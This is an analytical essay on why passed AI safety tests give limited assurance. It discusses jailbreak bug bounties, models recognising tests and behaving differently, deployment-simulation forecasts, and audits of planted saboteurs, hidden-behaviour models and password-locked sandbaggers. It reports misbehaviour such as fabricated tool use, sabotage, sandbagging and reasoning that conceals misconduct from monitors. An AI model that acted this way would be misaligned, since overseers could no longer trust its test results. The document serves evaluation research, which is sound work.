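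*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind at Anthropic. The system was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added classifiers, which monitor each conversation and can block a response. Testers in a bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, looked for a single method to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. Testers took 30 hours to find one method that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nobody found a method that did so for all eight.

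No method answered all eight questions, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovering one that does is about one per 580 hours. One method answered more than five, so the bound for methods that do so is about one per 370 hours. Both bounds are valid if discoveries are independent and equally likely in every hour.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the new system was the most robust of the four they tested, because it had the fewest serious flaws per attempt. It may well be better, but the evidence is fairly thin, and the result could also be luck. Testers had found 13 such flaws in the oldest system in 695,000 attempts. At the same rate, they would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but no more than one about 12% of the time.

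A bound of this sort holds only for searchers whose skills and methods are similar to those of the people in the test. In 569,000 attempts on one of the earlier systems, nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got it to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme then found methods that worked across the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

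How the hours are divided among testers matters too. If every successful method takes one person at least 40 hours to develop, a hundred testers who each stop after 30 hours will find nothing in 3,000 hours, while ten testers who each work for 300 hours might find several. This concern is realistic because the only method that got another of the four systems to answer all the questions took 100 hours to discover.

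Even the total number of hours spent testing is uncertain. For an earlier bug bounty, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated 4,720 hours from activity logs and a survey of the testers, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If a search of that size found nothing, the upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one per 2,500 hours at the high end of the interval and one per 1,100 at the low end, which a cautious evaluator would use.

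### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a test unrepresentative even if the evaluator uses exactly the requests that users will send. If a model behaves well only when it notices signs of a test, the absence of those signs is a trigger in Srivastava's sense, rare in testing but present in nearly every real conversation. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 provide evidence about requests it takes to be real, so the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, passing them all gives no bound for requests it takes to be real.

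How much this matters depends on whether models can recognise tests and whether they then behave differently. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied both questions in 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they asked each model to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training models to follow instructions improved recognition more than increasing their size did.

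Much of this ability came from noticing the prompt's format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had done well dropped to about chance. This weakens the case that the models understood their situation, but a model that refuses more often whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark question will still distort an evaluator's results, whether or not it understands what a test is.

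One study tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, both in their original form and with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 comparisons with the original, 21 showed a statistically significant change. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better when they think someone is checking. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. The framings clearly affected some models, but the pattern cannot be explained simply by models being more careful in tests than in real use.

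Another experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. One model, a small DeepSeek variant, firmly refused 16.5% of requests that the researchers presented as real and 10.7% of matched requests presented as hypothetical. It complied outright at nearly the same rate in both cases, and more ambiguous answers to the hypothetical requests accounted for most of the difference. A test that looks artificial might therefore understate how often this model refuses real users.

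Telling a model about its situation is different from letting it work the situation out, so some researchers instead use steering, which pushes the model's internal activations toward or away from a pattern associated with being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that harmful requests to a Llama model succeeded about 7.5 percentage points less often when they steered it toward the pattern for real use, and about 7.5 points more often when they steered it toward the pattern for tests. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several reasoning models and found effects that varied in size and direction.

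Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closer to the usual worry that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering the model away from mentioning that it was in a test made it more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When they suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

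When a model behaves worse after an intervention suppresses its awareness of being tested, the intervention may have weakened good behaviour directly, even if awareness had no effect on it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their ordinary levels. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests.

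Refusals fell even on requests where the model had not mentioned a test to begin with, so the drop could not have come from the model no longer saying "this is a test". On a fixed set of such requests, the refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when the researchers held 30,000 of these neurons steady, and to 54.5% when they held randomly chosen neurons steady.

The researchers then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. This contribution accounted for about half of the fall in refusals. The missing statements about tests accounted for only 4% to 10%, and the data were consistent with their having no effect. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from awareness that the model did not express or from other internal changes. These shares apply to one model, but they are a good reason not to treat every steering result as a measure of the effect of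 awareness.

Other evidence suggests that a model's statements about being tested may have little effect on its answers. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. They also cite studies in which models that mentioned tests tended to score as safer. That correlation could arise even if mentioning tests does not make models safer, for instance if requests that look more like tests are also easier to recognise as harmful.

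If a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on its behaviour, counting them is a poor way to check whether awareness has spoiled a test. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When its researchers asked afterwards, version 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests as tests and version 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that version 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

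A model can also behave differently during tests without mentioning a test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that researchers had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in style remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, because the models had been trained to show it.

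Another approach is to read the model's activations, but the results so far are discouraging. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones fairly well but was almost useless for predicting which responses would mention a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness, and in most of the models the signal correlated with such signs no better than a random direction did.

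Donnelly and colleagues tested detectors against a clearer standard. They trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. None of the detectors they tried, including ten probes, could reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations. However, without further instructions the model added the symbol to its answers for 91% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and for none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It seems to have learned to recognize exams, so the experiment is weaker evidence about detecting awareness in safety tests.

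Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. That seems reasonable when nobody can say how the model would have behaved if it had not thought it was being tested. However, a low rate of such remarks would not have established whether the model was aligned either.

Experiments that find test awareness has little effect on a model's behaviour cannot support a very small bound on its failure rate, because most of them measure changes of several percentage points in how often a model refuses. If awareness suppressed a failure that would otherwise occur once in a thousand requests, a comparison using 200 requests would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such failure. Yet that failure rate would be a thousand times the limit in the nerve-agent claim. An evaluator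 could run the full 3 million trials on inputs with fewer signs of a test, such as simulated traffic, but she would still need a way to tell whether the model had recognised them as tests.

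## Simulating deployment before release

Developers can take realistic test inputs from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI tested whether they could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with it.

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next reply. They regenerate only one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any new kinds, freeze the instructions that a judge model will use for each kind, and count how often each occurs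 to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same judge applies the same instructions to its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

This procedure supplies a reference class that hand-written tests lack. Experts can write prompts for every harm on a list, but nobody knows how often users send similar prompts, so the share on which the model fails is a poor guide to its failure rate in use. A random sample of recent messages contains each kind of request about as often as users send it.

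OpenAI's usual tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. To turn the scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate in three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for help with non-violent crime, and the forecast from the fitted line was 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

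### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The rates describe only the remaining conversations.

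For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. They preregistered the forecasts, filing them publicly with the hypotheses and scoring rules. They predicted that the simulation would do better than both Challenging Prompts and assuming no change since the previous model, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

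Preregistration stops researchers from adjusting a forecast to fit the outcome, but here the timing was not ideal. The team filed its first forecasts in early March 2026, around the time GPT-5.4 was released, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without seeing the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

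The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also covered became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). But the two methods disagreed on only five cases, and three of those concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had found no failures in any of the models and so could not detect a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

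Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast can get a high correlation without predicting any change between models, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

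The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

To compare the simulation with the assumption of no change, the researchers used a score based on how surprising each forecast made the outcome. If the judge finds K cases in N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

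−(K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)),

divided by N. Lower scores are better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the study gave no support to the main hypothesis (the p-value was 0.66).

That result depended heavily on one category, fabricated facts. Without it, the simulation would have had the better average. The preregistration had also listed the previous model's rate for this category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the simulation appeared to be ahead until the team corrected this. The score gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. Extremist content became about five times as common, and the simulation predicted only a small part of the increase, yet this barely affected the average. A developer mainly worried about rare, severe failures would need a different score.

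The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The evidence that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts is also fairly weak. The simulation had the better score in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the team had found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirming their hypothesis.

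### The largest error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour to fall by about 85%, when in fact it more than tripled.

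Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, it was based on about three cases, and its 95% upper confidence bound would be about 4 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times higher than that bound. The bound accounts for random variation in the researchers' sample of conversations, but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

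Two such differences matter. The simulated environment may not work like the real one, and users may send different messages to the new model. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release. Write r(X→Y) for the rate of misbehaviour when model X replies to conversations from model Y's release, and r(X) for model X's rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

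The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of the changed traffic, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of the environment.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since corrected. That is reassuring about the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But a developer looking at the forecast before release would have had no obvious reason to distrust it.

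A forecast may also look accurate because the traffic makes it too high and the environment makes it too low by a similar amount. If only one of these errors changes, the next forecast could be badly wrong.

Traffic changes even while the model stays the same. In many categories, the weekly rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI updating the model's instructions, but the pattern suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations instead of a sample from several months.

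### Whether models recognise the simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also examined whether the model would classify replayed conversations as tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

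The traditional tests were easy to spot because many contained exam-style questions or required a file called solution.py. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned in writing about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of cases. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations and close to that in simulated ones.

This comparison was probably an easier test of the simulation than a real forecast would be, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might detect that it did not write them.

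Later results give some reason for concern that models may notice they are being tested. For the GPT-6 Astra release, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and checked the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Astra showed such signs in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may be due to Astra mentioning tests more readily. Astra still behaved better than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, but the models may have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without saying so.

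### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder if the model can edit files, run programs or send requests over a network. The files and websites may have changed since the original session, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harms that the test is supposed to predict.

To solve this, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the imitator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some online services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost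 exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had refined the imitator's instructions over eight rounds against a judge of this kind, while also strengthening the judge. The 49.5% figure may therefore overstate how well the simulation would fool a new judge. In tests for two later releases, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it mistook the simulated session for the real one about 42% of the time. Even a simulation that fools the judge could contain clues that the model under test would notice.

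### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so the researchers tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers forecast misbehaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 100,000 of these conversations for each model. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

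*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared forecasts based on WildChat conversations with real rates of misbehaviour for five OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but accuracy differed greatly between kinds of misbehaviour. For six kinds connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of that sort. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

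Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which can show that a statement contradicts the model's own conclusions. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. Perhaps ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, though Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings might instead reflect common faults such as making things up. GPT-5.4 may also favour other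 OpenAI models.

An outside evaluator can use WildChat to compare models, but she can't check her forecast of a failure rate unless the developer publishes the actual rate. Sheahan and Carroll measured errors for OpenAI's models. The errors may be larger for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has used the method in several system cards, cautiously at first. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented it as a pilot, meant mainly to spot large increases in misbehaviour. It forecast about 47 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies, excluding the effect of filters and other safeguards that OpenAI expected to lower the rate. The later study measured 63.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

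Checking more forecasts would show how wrong they tend to be and help others judge the next one, but few have been checked so far. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. It instead compared simulated GPT-5.5 replies with real ones from the same period. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison tests the simulated environment, but not whether the old conversations resemble the ones users will have with the new model.

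A forecast about coding agents was more accurate. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found increases of a similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast used information that a developer would not have before any internal use.

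For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 serious misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, too large a difference to plausibly be chance. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's does. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

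No other laboratory appears to have published a comparable check of such forecasts against its own traffic.

### Rare failures, new uses and misuse

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. That limit is especially restrictive for a harm that few users ask about. If one request in 10,000 concerns the harm, as in the earlier example of a tolerated failure rate, a random sample of 700,000 conversations contains about 70 relevant ones. If none produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for relevant requests would be about 4%, whereas the nerve-agent claim allows a rate of one in a million.

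The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is similarly limited by the preregistered threshold of about 0.003%. An audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind. The only evidence that the audit would have found one is that it retrospectively identified calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI also tested a monitor for coding agents by removing each known kind of misbehaviour from its instructions in turn. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated serious.

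A larger sample would reveal rarer failures, but it would not reveal failures on requests that users have not yet made. People may ask a more capable model for things they knew the old one could not do, or a release may add a new tool. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger then never appears in testing, so replaying more conversations does not reduce the possible error at all. The four releases in the study were fairly similar models, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about larger changes.

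Determined misuse is hard to simulate for a related reason. Attackers in the sample wrote their messages in response to the old model's replies. If the new model refused differently, they would try something else, but the simulation stops after one reply. The sample also excludes temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might prefer. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to expert attacks on the model. The researchers suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This could make rare failures easier to measure if users have already sent the kinds of request that cause them.

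## How strongly a passed test supports the claim

A developer may have a run of trials without failures, a long search by experts that found nothing, and a favourable simulation. A safe model would probably produce all of these results, so how much they should raise confidence that the model is safe depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to produce them too.

Call a model safe if the developer's claim about it is true, and dangerous if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of a passed test is

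P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous),

where P(pass | safe) is the probability that a safe model passes. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is safe after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident in the claim, which means odds of 4 to 1. (Where those odds come from is a separate problem.) She runs a weak test, which a safe model passes with probability 0.99 and a dangerous one with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a pass raises the odds to 4.4 to 1 and her confidence to about 81%. If she instead runs a strong test, which a safe model still passes with probability 0.99 but a dangerous one with probability 0.05, the ratio is 19.8. A pass then raises the odds to about 79 to 1 and her confidence to about 99%.

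A safe model does equally well on both tests, so the whole difference comes from how a dangerous model would do. Failing the weak test is also much more informative than passing it. A dangerous model is ten times as likely as a safe one to fail, so a failure would cut her credence from 80% to about 29%.

After Anthropic published its system card for Claude 4, one critic asked whether the card would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned, which is a question about P(pass | dangerous). The critic also pointed out that Anthropic had run the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide it. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, a model that has only learned to behave well on those tests will also pass, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

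Members of the team behind the card shared part of this worry, but replied that they had not trained hard against the tests and that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up in an earlier version. This may be right, but it is a judgment about how a dangerous model would behave that an experiment can check.

### Trying the test on models known to be dangerous

A positive control is a model known to have the dangerous property. If evaluators run their test on several such models, the share that pass estimates P(pass | dangerous). *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's activations, describes its positive controls before its main results because, it argues, nobody can interpret a negative result until someone has shown that the test can give a positive one.

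In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five. A researcher who did not know which was which then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly.

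The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost among thousands of conversations in which even the benign models behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer who relied on the averages would have had a much weaker test.

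Three detections out of three is also a small sample. By the exact formula for a clean run, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 37%, so a saboteur of this kind might pass as often as 63% of the time. If the evaluator used 63% instead of 5% as the dangerous model's chance of passing, a pass would raise her credence from 80% to about 86%. These saboteurs also didn't try to hide what they were doing, and a model that did would presumably pass more often.

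In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had the investigated model continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

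If an audit caught 58% of dangerous models and cleared 99% of safe ones, a pass would raise the evaluator's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 90%. The 99% is an assumption, though. The investigator had to make ten guesses about every model, so its detection rates don't measure how often it would clear a safe one.

The detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. At a 22.2% detection rate, a pass would raise the evaluator's credence only to about 84%.

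Some behaviours were also far easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An evaluator who wants one detection rate has to decide which planted models the real danger would resemble, which is the reference class problem again. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models trained to have a gender or race bias, the more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor discovered it by prompting (the correlation was 0.79). Evaluators who chose such forthcoming models as controls would overestimate how well their test detects bias.

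### Why natural failures may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that a natural failure would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models trained this way with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training. An automated investigator that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general aim as one that could only send prompts, and more than 30 times as good at identifying the details.

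Most of these traces disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. A failure that emerges during a developer's normal training, which uses hugely varied data, may therefore leave few traces. This mainly affects tests that look inside the model, but Sheshadri and colleagues list it as a limitation of their benchmark.

Planted failures also usually occur often. Researchers check that a planted behaviour appears before they use the model as a control, so they have little use for one that shows up once in a million responses. A test of 300 trials will usually catch a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but catching it is almost no evidence that the test would catch one that occurs once in 100,000 trials. To check a test of the nerve-agent claim, an evaluator would need a control that failed only slightly more often than once in a million relevant conversations.

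### Drawing out a hidden capability

Some planted models are probably harder to catch than natural ones, because their makers set out to fool the evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between model makers and evaluators over sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three benign models distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. Another team, which did not know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to find them by prompting the models, reading their answers and examining their activations.

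The investigators flagged all three benign models and one of the sandbaggers, and cleared only the other sandbagger. In this contest, a pass was, if anything, evidence that a model was unsafe. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate a detection rate, but the result illustrates why P(pass | safe) needs measuring too.

The investigators then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the sandbagger they had missed. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved benign models too.

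If training raises a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model may have been hiding what it knew, or it may have learned the material during training. The difference matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, because she can use the higher score in either case. Using that score makes a dangerous model less likely to pass.

But training restored the hidden ability only when the examples came from the test on which the model was underperforming. To test the nerve-agent claim, the evaluator might therefore need correct examples of the help that the claim rules out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to restore in models locked with a password than in models that hide them for reasons of their own.

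### How the chance of a miss depends on the danger

"Dangerous" covers a wide range, and a test may catch an extremely dangerous model while missing one that is only slightly too dangerous to release. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, represent this mathematically. They place all systems on a single scale of danger, y, and let r(y) be the sensitivity of the available tests at each level. A system at level y has crossed a threshold y* if y is greater than y*. The probability that every test misses this is

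e^(−A), where A = ∫ r(u) du, integrated from y* to y.

A is the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's true level. It is small if the tests are insensitive or the system is only just over the threshold.

In one of the paper's scenarios, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the tests would miss the most dangerous possible system, at 10, about 8% of the time (e^(−2.5)), which is consistent with the paper's result of just under 10%. They would miss a system at 5.5 about 78% of the time. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has written tests for abilities that no model has yet shown, the chance of missing the most dangerous system rises to about 41%. If the threshold is also raised to 8, all the relevant tests are weak and the chance rises to about 82%.

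These numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues say that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations, and they expect sensitivity to fall if models deliberately underperform. Their formula also leaves out false alarms. It implies that a developer should concentrate on tests at and just above the level of danger the claim rules out, because passing easier tests does not affect A, no matter how many the model passes.

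### Tests with the same blind spot

Bova and colleagues assume that when evaluators add tests at some level of danger, the new results are independent of the old ones. Doubling the sensitivity at every level then squares the chance of a miss, so a 41% chance falls to about 17%. If the new tests miss the same things as the old ones, the chance stays at 41%.

Multiplying likelihood ratios makes the same assumption. Under that assumption, two passes on the strong test would give a ratio of 19.8 × 19.8, or about 392, and leave the evaluator with a credence of 99.94%. But a dangerous model may have passed the first test because no test of that type could expose it, in which case it will also pass the next one.

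Let b be the share of dangerous models that every test of this type misses, and m the chance that any other dangerous model passes one test. The probability that a dangerous model passes k tests is then

b + (1 − b)·mᵏ.

If b is 4% and m is about 1%, a dangerous model passes one test 5% of the time, as before. It passes two tests 4.01% of the time, whereas it would pass two independent tests 0.25% of the time. After two passes, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 99, compared with about 1 in 1,600 if the tests were independent. No number of further passes could raise the likelihood ratio above 1/b, which is 25, or the evaluator's credence in the safety claim above about 99%.

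Tests miss the same failures when they use the same faulty judge, when the same people think up the prompts, or when the model can recognise all of them as tests. Even tests that use different methods can miss the same failures. Against the hardest models in AuditBench, 9 of the 12 additional tools gave worse results than ordinary chat, and none improved the detection rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An investigator who tried all twelve would have gained much less than from twelve independent tests.

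Two methods in the same benchmark tended to miss different behaviors. Petri, the Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, was slightly worse than ordinary chat on average. But with Petri's results the investigator found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat, while its successes with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Passing both methods is therefore stronger evidence than passing either one twice. The best way to measure how much stronger is to run the models with planted behaviors through the complete set of tests and count how many pass everything.

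### Severe tests

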